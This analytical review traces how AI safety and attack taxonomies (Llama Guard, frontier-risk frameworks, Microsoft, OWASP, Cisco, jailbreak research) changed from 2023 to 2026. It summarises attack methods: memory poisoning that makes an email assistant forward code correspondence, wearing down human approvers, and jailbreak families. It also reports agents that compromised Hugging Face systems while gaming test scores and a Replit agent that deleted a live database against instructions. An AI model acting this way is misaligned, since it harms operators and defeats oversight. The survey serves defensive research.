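Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that developers use as a filter to label a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) defines six categories for the first version: Violence & Hate, Sexual Content, Guns & Illegal Weapons, Regulated or Controlled Substances, Suicide & Self-Harm, and Criminal Planning.

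A taxonomy names the classes of hazard, and its guidelines define what counts as a violation within each class. Categories with the same name can have different guidelines, as with Suicide & Self-Harm. Under Llama Guard's first guidelines, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is inappropriate. Under AILuminate's guidelines, a reply fails only if it enables, encourages or endorses self-harm. An entirely supportive reply without a link would be unsafe under Llama Guard's and acceptable under AILuminate's.

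Llama Guard's input includes its guidelines every time it classifies a conversation. The guidelines are a numbered list of categories with descriptions of what is and isn't allowed, and the conversation follows them. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of any categories violated. A developer can therefore change what counts as unsafe by editing the guidelines.

For this to work, the model has to use the list it is given instead of the one it was trained on. To encourage this, Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories that an example didn't violate. In other examples, they removed every category the conversation did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that had only memorised that bomb-making is bad would get these examples wrong. They also shuffled the numbering of the categories.

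Inan and colleagues report that the model also worked with unfamiliar policies when given only the names and descriptions of the new categories or two to four examples of each. On two public datasets with other definitions of unwanted content, it matched or beat existing moderation tools. But they trained it on fewer than 14,000 labelled prompts and replies, including 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm. It probably would not follow a new guideline equally well on every subject.

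Meta replaced the categories despite the flexible design. Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, used 11 of MLCommons' 13 categories. The change split both Violence & Hate and Sexual Content, and merged the categories for drugs and criminal planning into broader classes of crime. Only two of the six original names remained, so strict retention was 33% after four months. Lenient retention was 100% because the new categories still covered every old subject.

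Changes in model capabilities do not explain this turnover. Meta presented the switch as support for an emerging industry standard, and Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, who co-wrote the first Llama Guard paper, also contributed to MLCommons' version 0.5.

Llama Guard 3 followed in July 2024 with 14 categories. It used the full 13 and added Code Interpreter Abuse, which covers attempts to misuse the tool a model runs programs with. Meta released it with models that could call such tools, so this addition does follow from a new ability. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, could also read images but kept the same 14 categories.

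By then MLCommons had merged elections into Specialised Advice, while Meta still had a separate category for false information about how elections work. A reply that gives a correct polling date without a disclaimer should therefore pass under Meta's Llama Guard standard but fail under MLCommons' AILuminate standard. This matters in practice because MLCommons' free demonstration test uses Llama Guard to judge replies.

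### Classifiers that read a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the separation further. Its two open-weight models each read a policy written by the developer, reason about whether content violates it, and return a decision with an explanation. Unlike Llama Guard, which learned one taxonomy and could adapt to others, they have no taxonomy of their own. A games forum could ban discussion of cheating and later exempt single-player games by editing its policy, without retraining a model.

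OpenAI recommended it for harms that are new or changing quickly, and for cases where a developer has too few examples to train a dedicated classifier. The company also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. In its own products, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to decide which content gets the slower check, so a harm they weren't trained to detect may never reach the model that reads the policy.

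A policy that is read at run time is easy to revise, but somebody still has to notice that it needs revising, and its writer can only describe harms they have thought of. Frequent revisions also make results harder to compare over time. If a developer rewrites the policy every month, the violation counts for March and June may measure different things. Even if the policy stays the same, a newer model may interpret the same sentence differently, which changes what counts as a violation. AILuminate's human annotators face a similar problem. Their guidance lets a chatbot repeat common knowledge but not combine available facts into a plan for a crime, so a model that is better at combining facts will violate it more often even if the guidance hasn't changed.

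### Severe risks in company frameworks and the EU Code

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework that lists the abilities they consider most dangerous and the precautions they will take if a model develops them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 and April 2025, Google's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, and the Code. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

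| Subject | OpenAI 2023 | OpenAI 2025 | Google 2024 | Google 2025 | Anthropic 2024 | EU Code 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CBRN | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological moved to a research list | Biosecurity | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN |
| Hacking | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cyber | Under study, no threshold | Cyber offence |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Part of model autonomy | AI self-improvement | Machine learning R&D | Machine learning R&D | AI R&D | No separate category |
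| Acting without human control | Model autonomy | Several entries on the research list | Autonomy | Instrumental reasoning | A checkpoint for further testing | Loss of control |
| Influence on people | Persuasion | None | None | Harmful manipulation | None | Harmful manipulation |

Weapons and hacking appear in every column, though their boundaries change. Google widened its weapons category from biology to all four kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI narrowed its category by moving nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects that need more research before it sets thresholds.

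All three companies included some version of autonomy in their early frameworks, and all three later replaced or demoted it. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, which the 2024 version turned into a checkpoint that triggers more testing. OpenAI split model autonomy into narrower categories and, of these, kept thresholds only for self-improvement. The companies probably made these changes because most uses of autonomy are harmless, and once they were selling agents that worked alone for hours, autonomy no longer distinguished dangerous models from ordinary products.

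### Persuasion and manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. That September, Google added harmful manipulation to its own, defining it as the misuse of a model's manipulative abilities to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A change in AI capabilities seems unlikely to explain both decisions, since they were only five months apart and the two companies had models of similar strength.

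OpenAI dropped persuasion from its 2025 framework because the criteria for inclusion had changed, not because its models had become less persuasive. In 2024, it had rated o1, its first reasoning model, as a medium risk for persuasion. The 2025 framework admits a category only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Severe means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because propaganda usually works slowly and its effects are difficult to measure. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

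Google said it added harmful manipulation because of research on how generative AI can manipulate people. The EU Code may also have contributed, since it made harmful manipulation one of its four named risks in July 2025, and Google announced later that month that it would sign. OpenAI also signed, which obliged it to assess a risk it had removed from its own framework three months earlier. Someone who compared only the two editions of OpenAI's framework would miss this obligation.

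Anthropic took a third position in its 2024 policy, mentioning highly persuasive models as a potential danger but making no commitments about them because it considered the ability too poorly understood. All three companies could agree on the facts about persuasion and still make these different decisions, because they disagree about what a severe-risk list is for.

The Code's drafts also changed. The first, in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk. Two of them, large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, are not separate categories in the final list of four. Companies may now converge on those four for legal reasons. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has written a sample framework for a hypothetical developer that draws mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. If many companies copy such a template, their categories will look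 stable and widely accepted, but that agreement would be weak evidence that each company had examined the risks and reached the same list independently.

### Do categories named for harms last longer?

Harm categories have a mixed record across editions. MLCommons kept 12 of 13, Meta kept only two of six, and OpenAI dropped its persuasion category after 16 months. Names for techniques also have a mixed record. Prompt injection has appeared in every edition of OWASP's list, but Cisco merged it with jailbreaks in the second version of its taxonomy. According to Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, the distinction was difficult to apply, and five researchers asked to classify the hardest attacks would probably disagree.

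Cisco's merger points to an overlap between attack categories. A message that gets around both the developer's instructions and the model's training is both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. Better models didn't create this ambiguity, although agents probably made it more common by giving attackers more instructions to override. Harm categories mostly avoid the problem, because it is easier to tell whether a reply helped someone build a chemical weapon or libelled a neighbour.

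The harm categories that lasted best cover harms that criminal or civil law defined long before AI companies had to, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation, defamation and chemical weapons. The unstable ones (elections, persuasion, manipulation, bias and discrimination) concern influence and fairness, where people disagree about what counts as harm and how to measure it. Naming a category for a harm seems to help mainly when an agreed definition of that harm already exists. The evidence for this pattern is much weaker than the number of categories suggests, because it comes from a handful of lists whose writers read one another's work.

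New abilities account for only some of the edits. The clearest cases are three additions that concern systems that act: Code Interpreter Abuse, MLCommons' draft on agent privacy, and a new objective for "agentic autonomy failures" in Cisco's second version. The rewriting of autonomy probably belongs with them, and it is the only case here in which new abilities seem to have made an old category less useful. Meta's switch to the MLCommons names, the elections merger and the removal of persuasion were choices about standards, test design and company policy that could have been made with the same models. Google's harmful manipulation category could have come from research, the Code or both, and comparing editions can't show which.

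## Agent risk catalogues after a year of red teaming

Comparing editions of a taxonomy shows what its maintainers changed, but rarely whether the older edition was right. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures comes closer to a test. The company's AI Red Team published the first edition in April 2025 and later described it as largely forward-looking. After twelve months of attacking deployed agents, the team published a second edition in June 2026, which partly shows how well the first anticipated the failures they found.

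### How Microsoft made the forecast

Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, started from the abilities that make a system an agent. They interviewed outside developers, consulted Microsoft's research, security and product teams, and settled on five: acting autonomously, observing an environment, changing it, remembering, and working with other agents. They then looked for ways these abilities could fail, both in existing systems and in ones developers were still planning. They also reviewed code and tried to make real agents fail, so the first edition includes some failures they observed as well as ones they predicted. Microsoft called the taxonomy "a first iteration" when announcing it.

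The first edition arranges its 27 categories in a grid. It separates security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates ten novel failures, which Bryan and colleagues considered unique to agents, from 17 existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. They left out ordinary language model faults unless agents added something to them.

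All six of the novel security failures involve systems of several agents. In agent injection, for example, an attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and instructs them all to vote the same way. The existing security failures, such as indirect prompt injection and incorrect permissions, are more familiar. The line between novel and existing was already uncertain in 2025. Memory poisoning counts as existing, although Bryan and colleagues noted that few AI systems had previously had memory.

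They tested memory poisoning on an email assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attacker's email told the assistant to adopt a new rule and forward its correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The attack worked on four of ten later emails about code. In the other six cases, the assistant replied without checking its memory. After the team changed the assistant's standing instructions to make it check first, the attack worked more than 80% of the time.

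A test with ten emails and one model is too small to establish how often this failure occurs. But an assistant that uses its memory more reliably is both more useful and easier to exploit, so the failure can become more serious as systems improve, even if its definition stays the same.

### What twelve months of attacks found

Microsoft's red team most consistently exploited human-in-the-loop bypass, in which an attacker gets past the step where a person has to approve an action. The red teamers wore users down with repeated requests, manipulated systems that asked for approval only some of the time, and split harmful actions into steps too small to seem worth reviewing. In several engagements, an outside input led to stolen data or wider network access with no human action after the agent was started. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, often in combination.

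The first edition did well here, with a category for each of these three failures. Its example of the first was a user who gets so many approval requests that they stop reading them. In May 2025, the news article *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) reported that Pete Bryan, who led the taxonomy, considered the most important threats to be these three and agent compromise, in which an attacker takes over an agent's instructions or model. Someone who picked four of the 27 categories at random would include all three about 0.14% of the time (24 of 17,550 combinations), but Bryan wasn't picking at random, since indirect prompt injection was already well known and his team had just demonstrated memory poisoning. Agent compromise is hard to score because a successful injection can also count as a compromise.

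The six novel security failures are harder to assess because Microsoft's summary of its most common findings mentions none of them by name. Perhaps few of the systems Microsoft tested had several agents, or perhaps the red team had easier ways in. An attacker who can succeed with one email has little reason to plant ten agents in a voting scheme. Either way, the division between novel and existing failures was a poor guide to which would be most common in the first year. Among the most frequent failures, all those named in the first edition were existing ones.

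Microsoft says the engagements confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but its announcement doesn't identify the ones that failed. They are hard to guess because most entries only claim that a failure can happen, and a year without seeing it doesn't refute that. Bryan and colleagues did make some claims that were easier to refute, such as which kinds of system each novel failure was likely to affect. The announcement also mentions no removals. If Microsoft kept all 27 categories and added seven, the list grew by about a quarter and no category was removed because of a failed prediction.

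The evidence for these findings is thin. It comes only from Microsoft's engagements, and the company describes frequency in words such as "very high" without giving the number of engagements or a count for each category. "High frequency" could mean that an attack worked on most of the systems where the team tried it, or that the team tried it often.

The list also affects what red teamers look for. Microsoft offered the first edition as a guide to probing systems for failures, so its own team was presumably more likely to test for what the guide named. The seven additions show that the team could find failures outside the list, but Microsoft now tells red teamers to treat all seven as mandatory. Partly for that reason, a third edition will probably report that they are common.

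Red teaming also reveals little about most of the 11 safety failures. In one of them, a company hands its bookkeeping to an agent and can no longer do its own accounts when the supplier goes out of business, which a simulated attack wouldn't show. An exception is the safety category for approval requests that don't tell users what they are approving. This category described poor design in 2025, but by 2026 it described part of an attack, because an attacker can manipulate the agent's description of its actions. Microsoft now recommends writing approval requests from the agent's actual tool calls instead.

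### Are the seven additions new?

Microsoft attributed the revision to the red teaming and to the spread of OpenClaw, agents that operate graphical interfaces, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools. An early audit of OpenClaw found 512 vulnerabilities, and 99 vulnerabilities published in 2025 were in MCP-related software.

| Category added in 2026 | What it covers | Closest entry in 2025 |
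|---|---|---|
| Agentic Supply Chain Compromise | A plugin or other outside component contains written instructions that change what the agent does | Tool compromise |
| Goal Hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal without fully compromising it | Agent compromise |
| Inter-Agent Trust Escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions, and the agent that assigns the work doesn't check | Agent impersonation |
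| Computer Use Agent Visual Attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent | Indirect prompt injection |
| Session Context Contamination | Material that an attacker supplies early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong | Memory poisoning |
| MCP / Plugin Abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for example by altering a tool's description | Tool compromise |
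| Capability / Architecture Disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks for approval | None |

The visual attack is the strongest candidate for a new failure mode because it depends on an ability that text-only systems lack, but it is only partly new. The 2025 definition of indirect prompt injection already covered any data source an agent takes in, which would include a screenshot. The attack also exploits the same weakness, since the agent still can't distinguish the material it processes from its instructions. A separate category is still justified because the attack needs a different defence, as a filter that checks the text of incoming documents won't catch tiny writing in an image.

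Goal Hijacking is a subdivision of an old category, as Microsoft more or less acknowledges. The first edition covered agent compromise but didn't separate how an attacker gets control from what the attacker wants the agent to do. Bryan and colleagues had already listed deliberate manipulation of an agent's purpose as an effect of several failures, and the second edition makes that effect a category. The argument for the change is that an agent can pursue the wrong goal while its original instructions are intact, and a check for altered instructions would miss this. However, the change also makes the categories overlap more. For example, a web page with hidden text that redirects an agent belongs under both Goal Hijacking and indirect prompt injection.

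Session Context Contamination also subdivides an existing category, because the first edition's definition of memory included short-term memory. The distinction is useful because a company can inspect and clean a stored memory, but it has to monitor a whole session to notice contamination there. Most of the systems that Microsoft attacked had no way to do this.

Inter-Agent Trust Escalation fills a gap between older definitions. Agent impersonation required an attacker to introduce a new agent, so it didn't cover an existing agent that overstated its permissions. Microsoft compares the new category to the "confused deputy", an old software problem in which a program with extensive privileges uses them on behalf of someone who shouldn't have them. Unlike in the older problem, ordinary language causes the confusion.

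Microsoft calls the supply chain category novel because agents were the first systems to read tool descriptions from public registries and act on them, although the first edition's entry on tools already covered a compromised tool that feeds an agent new instructions. The main change is that the component is malicious before anyone installs it, so the defence is to check where it came from. Attacks on agents can also use the older kind of supply chain compromise, which delivers malicious code. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use. The backdoored version was online for three hours in March 2026, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times.

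MCP / Plugin Abuse is the only category that Microsoft named after a particular protocol. Teams that run MCP software can use it directly, and the 99 published vulnerabilities are a good reason to have it. But names like this have a poor record. OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design after one edition, and MITRE renamed its technique for compromised plugins. The category also overlaps with supply chain compromise, since a poisoned tool description from a public registry fits both. One attack it covers should still outlast MCP, because a malicious tool server could override the behaviour of trusted ones under any protocol that connects an agent to several suppliers.

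Capability disclosure is an old failure that the first edition left out. Chatbots had been revealing their system prompts for years, and OWASP had added an entry for this in 2024. Microsoft now argues that the consequences have changed, because a leaked prompt mostly embarrasses a chatbot's owner, but in an agent it can reveal to an attacker which tools are available and what triggers a request for approval. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, and the team often got them just by asking the agent.

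Of the seven additions, one depends on a new ability, one depends on a protocol, and one is an old failure with worse consequences. The other four divide or repair categories that Microsoft already had. Someone who counts a category as new whenever it needs a new defence would count more of the seven as new, and that may be the better rule for planning defences. But the additions suggest that the old categories did not become obsolete, because an analyst with only the first edition could have placed six of the seven, though not very precisely.

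### Cisco merged categories and added failures without attackers

While Microsoft was dividing categories, Cisco merged prompt injection and jailbreaks under a single objective, Goal Hijacking, nine months after the first version of its taxonomy. One reason was that a detector can become less reliable when it has to separate overlapping categories. Cisco gives no accuracy figures from before and after the merger, so the size of this effect is unknown. It kept the distinctions that affect defence, such as where the input came from, at a lower level of the taxonomy.

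Microsoft uses "goal hijacking" for a narrow pattern within the broader subject of compromised agents, while Cisco uses it for a broad category that includes a person talking a chatbot into giving forbidden advice. A crosswalk that matched the two by name would be badly wrong. Identifiers don't help much either, because Cisco reused "OB-002", which meant jailbreaks in the first version of its taxonomy and means Agentic Autonomy Failures in the second.

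Cisco's new objective, Agentic Autonomy Failures, covers agents that go wrong without an outside instruction. It has three techniques. In excessive agency, the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping a required approval. In goal drift, it replaces its task with a different one. In reward hacking, it produces the appearance of success, perhaps by gaming the measure people use to judge its work. If a user, document or tool supplied the new direction, Cisco classifies the case as Goal Hijacking instead.

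This boundary is sensible because the defences differ. Filtering incoming documents does not stop an agent from drifting on its own. But applying the boundary requires establishing that no outside instruction existed, which is difficult in a long session with hundreds of tool results. The techniques can also occur together. Cisco cites a case from July 2026 in which, according to OpenAI, agents with reduced safeguards coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many of the agents were trying to influence the scoring of a test. Cisco classifies the case as both reward hacking and excessive agency.

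To make such decisions consistent, Cisco wrote a long specification for each category, with borderline examples that fall inside and outside it. No human annotator could keep all of it in mind, but a language model can apply the whole text to every case. The specifications for the new techniques apply to everything an agent did during a task, and they distinguish a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself from one that a user has to stop.

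*AgentDoG2* (2026), the November edition of a research framework for agent safety, uses a simpler set of 21 failure labels. They describe only observable actions, tool calls and outputs, not an agent's motives. It keeps the January edition's division of failures into what an agent does and what it writes (*AgentDoG*, 2026).

### The OWASP agentic lists

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) came out on 17 February 2025, two months before Microsoft's first edition. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*, it had 15 threats, some entirely new and others amplified versions of older ones, a division similar to Microsoft's between novel and existing failures. In December 2025, OWASP kept all 15 and added two, for abuse of the protocols that agents use and for supply chain compromise. But OWASP left in an explanation that supply chain attacks need no new entry because the list for language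 model applications covers them. The new entry appears five pages later.

Five of Microsoft's seven additions have close counterparts among these 17 threats, and three of the counterparts date from February 2025: manipulation of an agent's goals, attacks on trust between agents, and poisoning of short-term memory. Bryan and colleagues cited OWASP's document as related work. Other people had already named several of the failures that Microsoft says its red team found and nobody had anticipated in the first edition, so the additions partly reflect omissions from that edition. Microsoft's other two additions, visual attacks and capability disclosure, have no entry of their own in OWASP's agentic lists.

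OWASP also published its shorter *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025. In the announcement, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that the risks "are not theoretical" and name an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries. The other four include Insecure Inter-Agent Communication and Cascading Failures, which fits Microsoft's results, where multi-agent failures were not among the most common findings.

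The failure that Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently has no separate entry in this top ten. The longer list includes an entry for attackers who overwhelm human reviewers. The nearest entry in the top ten is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate with polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. A user who approves the fortieth request without reading it hasn't been misled by an explanation, so testing only for the ten headings might miss this case.

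These lists are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Bryan and Dan Jones, leaders of Microsoft's red team, sat on the review board for the OWASP top ten, and six months later Microsoft added its own versions of two of the entries, on goal hijacking and supply chains. In late November 2026, OWASP still listed the December 2025 edition of the top ten as current, so there is no second edition to compare it with.

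### Incidents with no attacker

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on OWASP's ten categories. It collects 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. The researchers judged 451 of these to be within the scope of OWASP's list, and all 451 fit at least one category, including those from the nine months after the list came out.

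That figure is weaker evidence for the categories than it seems. About 78% of the 451 records fit more than one category, so the categories separate cases poorly. Kumar and colleagues also wrote the rules for assigning records, and the second reviewer could see the existing labels. When they sorted all 487 records by how each event began, using eight groups of their own, they put 113 under "other". Coverage of the same collection can therefore be 100% or 77%, depending on what the categories describe and how broad they are.

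The registry is more useful for showing failures that red teaming would miss. No attacker triggered the failure in 34 (42%) of the 81 records in which an agent built on generative AI acted and caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that public reports can't show how common each kind of failure is, and the true share could be much higher or lower. But all of Microsoft's additions describe things an attacker would do or want to know, which was likely because the team's job is to imitate attackers.

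One of the best-known failures without an attacker happened in July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of Rogue Agents. Cisco describes what is evidently the same incident and files it under excessive agency. Microsoft's first edition, published three months earlier, already had two imagined cases of an agent wrongly deleting data. It put the first, in which the agent clears a full database to make room for new entries, under misplaced priorities. It put the second, in which the agent misunderstands a request to "get rid of" a record, under misinterpreted instructions. Bryan and colleagues had foreseen this kind of accident quite well, but classifying it under their categories requires knowing why the agent did it.

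## Prompt attacks as classified in research papers from 2023 to 2026

Research groups usually publish new taxonomies under new names instead of revising old ones, so there is rarely a revision history showing which categories survived. The closest substitute is to check whether groups that start afresh keep arriving at the same categories. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a systematisation of earlier work, collects 44 taxonomies, standards and label sets for jailbreaks and prompt injections published between 2022 and September 2026. All 44 deal in some way with how attackers word a prompt, but no two divide that subject in the same way.

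### Two lists from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) attributed jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. In "competing objectives", the attacker makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for example by ordering it to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. In "mismatched generalization", the attacker writes a request in a form that the model can read but its safety training didn't cover, such as a cipher or a rare language. Wei and colleagues based most of the 30 jailbreak methods they tested on these two ideas.

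HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, collected about 600,000 adversarial prompts. Its organisers published a list of 29 techniques, showing which are kinds or parts of others. They compiled the list from the competition and earlier papers rather than deriving it from an account of how models work. Damianakis and Psounis point out that its categories overlap and that none of them covers social engineering.

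NIST's 2025 taxonomy still uses the terms for both causes, and so do later research papers. One reason may be that neither cause depends on a particular trick. Attackers can use a cipher only on a model that can read it, so mismatched generalization should persist for as long as models learn to read new forms of text faster than developers extend safety training to cover them. But two categories are too few for someone choosing what to test, so most later taxonomies name specific techniques.

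### Seven families and their older names

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) set out to consolidate the earlier lists. They refined their taxonomy using 1,364 conversations from two-hour sessions in which 48 students tried to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a small Italian language model. The taxonomy has seven families of jailbreak, and the paper gives the names that earlier researchers used for most of them.

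*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another systematisation, also uses seven types and assigns each of 34 published jailbreak methods to the type that matches its dominant mechanism. Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six classes. Each covers changes to one aspect of the attacker's text: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason it gives for complying, the situation it describes, or the form of answer it demands.

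| What the attacker does | 2023 lists | Giarrusso and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a role or a fictional setting | Cognitive hacking, virtualization (HackAPrompt) | Impersonation Attacks & Fictional Scenarios | Scenario Framing | Part of strategy-based |
| Claims a special mode or rank | Special case (HackAPrompt), in part | Privilege Escalation | Scenario Framing or Social Engineering | No separate type |
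| Argues, flatters or threatens | None | Persuasion | Social Engineering | Part of strategy-based |
| Distracts the model or splits the request | Distractors, payload splitting (HackAPrompt) | Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment | Mostly Obfuscation | Part of strategy-based |
| Encodes, misspells or translates the request | Mismatched generalization (Wei); obfuscation (HackAPrompt) | Encoding & Obfuscation | Obfuscation | Flaw-based or shuffle-based |
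| Forbids refusal or cancels earlier instructions | Competing objectives (Wei); refusal suppression, context ignoring (HackAPrompt) | Goal-Conflicting Attacks | Output Coercion or Instruction Manipulation | No separate type |
| Misleads the model through the conversation so far | Few shot (HackAPrompt), in part | Data Poisoning Attacks | Structural Spoofing or Social Engineering | Multi-round-based, in part |
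| Fakes system messages or tool results | Separators (HackAPrompt), in part | None | Structural Spoofing | None |
| Searches automatically for wording that works | None | Recorded separately | Left out on purpose | Logprob-based, LLM-based, template-based |

Role play and encoding match most clearly across the papers from 2023 to 2026. Techniques for suppressing refusals also recur, although Damianakis and Psounis split them between two classes.

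The later taxonomies add persuasion as a family of attacks, drawing on a 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues that derived 40 persuasion techniques from social science. Such attacks existed earlier, but the 2023 lists had no name for them. Damianakis and Psounis found that one of the 30 methods tested in *Jailbroken* gave the model a false reason to comply by presenting harmful text as examples for a classifier.

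Fake system messages and fake tool results are the other candidate for a new family. Only eight of the 29 taxonomies that Damianakis and Psounis compare in their main table have a category for them. The idea is not new either, since HackAPrompt had already listed separators, which make the attacker's text look like a new section of the prompt. The technique has probably become more useful to attackers, because an agent reads many more trusted formats than a chatbot does. In a competition to attack a simulated email assistant with live defences, 76% of a sample of 4,000 attacks used such fakes, compared with 35% of those in ordinary benchmarks.

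Some category names mean different things in different papers, so matching categories by name would be misleading. In OWASP's and NIST's lists, data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. Giarrusso and colleagues use the term for attacks within a single conversation, such as showing the model many invented examples of an assistant that complies. They also equate their goal-conflicting family with "goal hijacking" as used in a 2022 paper. Microsoft and Cisco later gave that term two other definitions.

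The families also describe parts of attacks more than whole attacks. In the Italian experiment, conversations that used any technique drew on about 1.8 of the seven families on average. The median benchmark attack in PIAtlas belongs to two classes. If a taxonomy allows only one label per attack, researchers must therefore choose which part matters most, and they choose differently.

The classification of Crescendo, a jailbreak published in 2024, depends on the taxonomy. The attacker starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. Xu and colleagues classify it as multi-round. Damianakis and Psounis put it under Social Engineering, because each turn builds on the model's earlier cooperation. It fits the "incremental poisoning" subcategory of Giarrusso and colleagues' Data Poisoning family. It has no place in the taxonomy of *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which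 covers only single-message attacks. All four treatments are reasonable, and none of the differences reflects a change in the attack.

The MLCommons taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. MLCommons took them all unrevised from version 0.7 of the benchmark, so their continued use, like that of NIST's current categories, is weak evidence that they still fit.

### Taxonomies that sort by something else

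Damianakis and Psounis sorted all 1,488 categories in the 44 schemes. They matched 779 to at least one PIAtlas class and set aside the other 709 (48%) because these describe something other than the wording, such as the attacker's goal or how the text arrives. A crosswalk can't match those categories to families of technique, however well the attacks are understood.

Three of Xu and colleagues' seven types, containing 16 of the 34 attacks, have this problem. They describe how an attacker finds a prompt that works. Logprob-based attacks use numerical signals from the model, LLM-based attacks use another model to write and refine prompts, and template-based attacks vary a set of existing prompts. Another model could produce a role play, a cipher or a persuasive argument, so readers can infer little about an attack's text from knowing that it is LLM-based. The distinction is still useful for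 estimating the resources an attack needs, or whether it requires access to the model's internals.

In *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by whether they take place during training or use, and by how much access the attacker has. They justify a new survey partly by arguing that older ones neglect agents and are out of date. When they discuss agents, they widen the meaning of "jailbreak". In their example, a user asks an agent to put 20 apples in a shopping cart, and an attacker makes it add ten bananas instead. This isn't a jailbreak under the older definition, which covers only behaviour that models are trained to refuse. A new ability therefore changed what the category includes, but comparing only the names of categories wouldn't reveal the change.

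Researchers have classified prompt injections by several principles. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes dividing an injection into components by function, and argues that earlier frameworks don't do this for agents and hybrid attacks. A previous taxonomy from the same team sorted injections by how they arrive, what medium they use and how they spread. HouYi, a 2023 framework, had already divided an injection into three components, although agents were rare at the time.

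Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify indirect injections by more than the attacker's text. They describe each injection along nine dimensions with two values each, such as whether it comes from a trusted source, whether the user can see it, and whether it is meant to change the agent's memory. They include a dimension only if it differs from the others and affects which defences work. Several labels depend on the user's task and the system's rules. In one example, a document contains an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. Sending the report is correct if the user told the agent to do what the document says, but a mistake if the user wanted only a summary.

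As a result, a case can change category without any change in the attack or the taxonomy. If a company decides to treat all internal email as trusted, an attack emailed by an insider moves from "untrusted source" to "trusted source". Its PIAtlas label would stay the same. Chang and colleagues' approach is better for choosing a defence, because a filter for untrusted sources would now miss the attack, while PIAtlas is better for comparing attacks from different years, because its labels depend only on the text.

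Damianakis and Psounis also report that none of the 1,488 categories required a seventh class. This is weaker evidence for their six classes than it appears, because their rules count any injected text that passes no other test as Instruction Manipulation, so no attack can fall outside the list. That class applies to 99% of the 4,663 benchmark attacks they labelled, so learning whether an attack belongs to it provides less than a tenth of a bit of information. Nearly all the information that distinguishes one attack from another comes from the other five classes. Damianakis and Psounis do state in advance that a new class would have to work through a part of the text that the six don't cover, appear in at least three independent sources and call for its own defence.

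### A taxonomy built from 932 papers

The taxonomies above rely mostly on their authors' reading. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to read a much larger collection. They took 932 papers, dated from early 2023 to April 2026, from a public database of research on attacks against language models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted every named attack that works on a finished model and noted whether each paper presented the attack as new.

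This produced 6,366 mentions in 863 papers. The other 69 contained no attacks of the right kind. Merging repeated mentions and alternative names reduced the total to 2,521 distinct attacks, which Iyer and colleagues call groups. Gemini then assigned most groups to the lowest-level categories, or leaves, of a taxonomy the team had designed.

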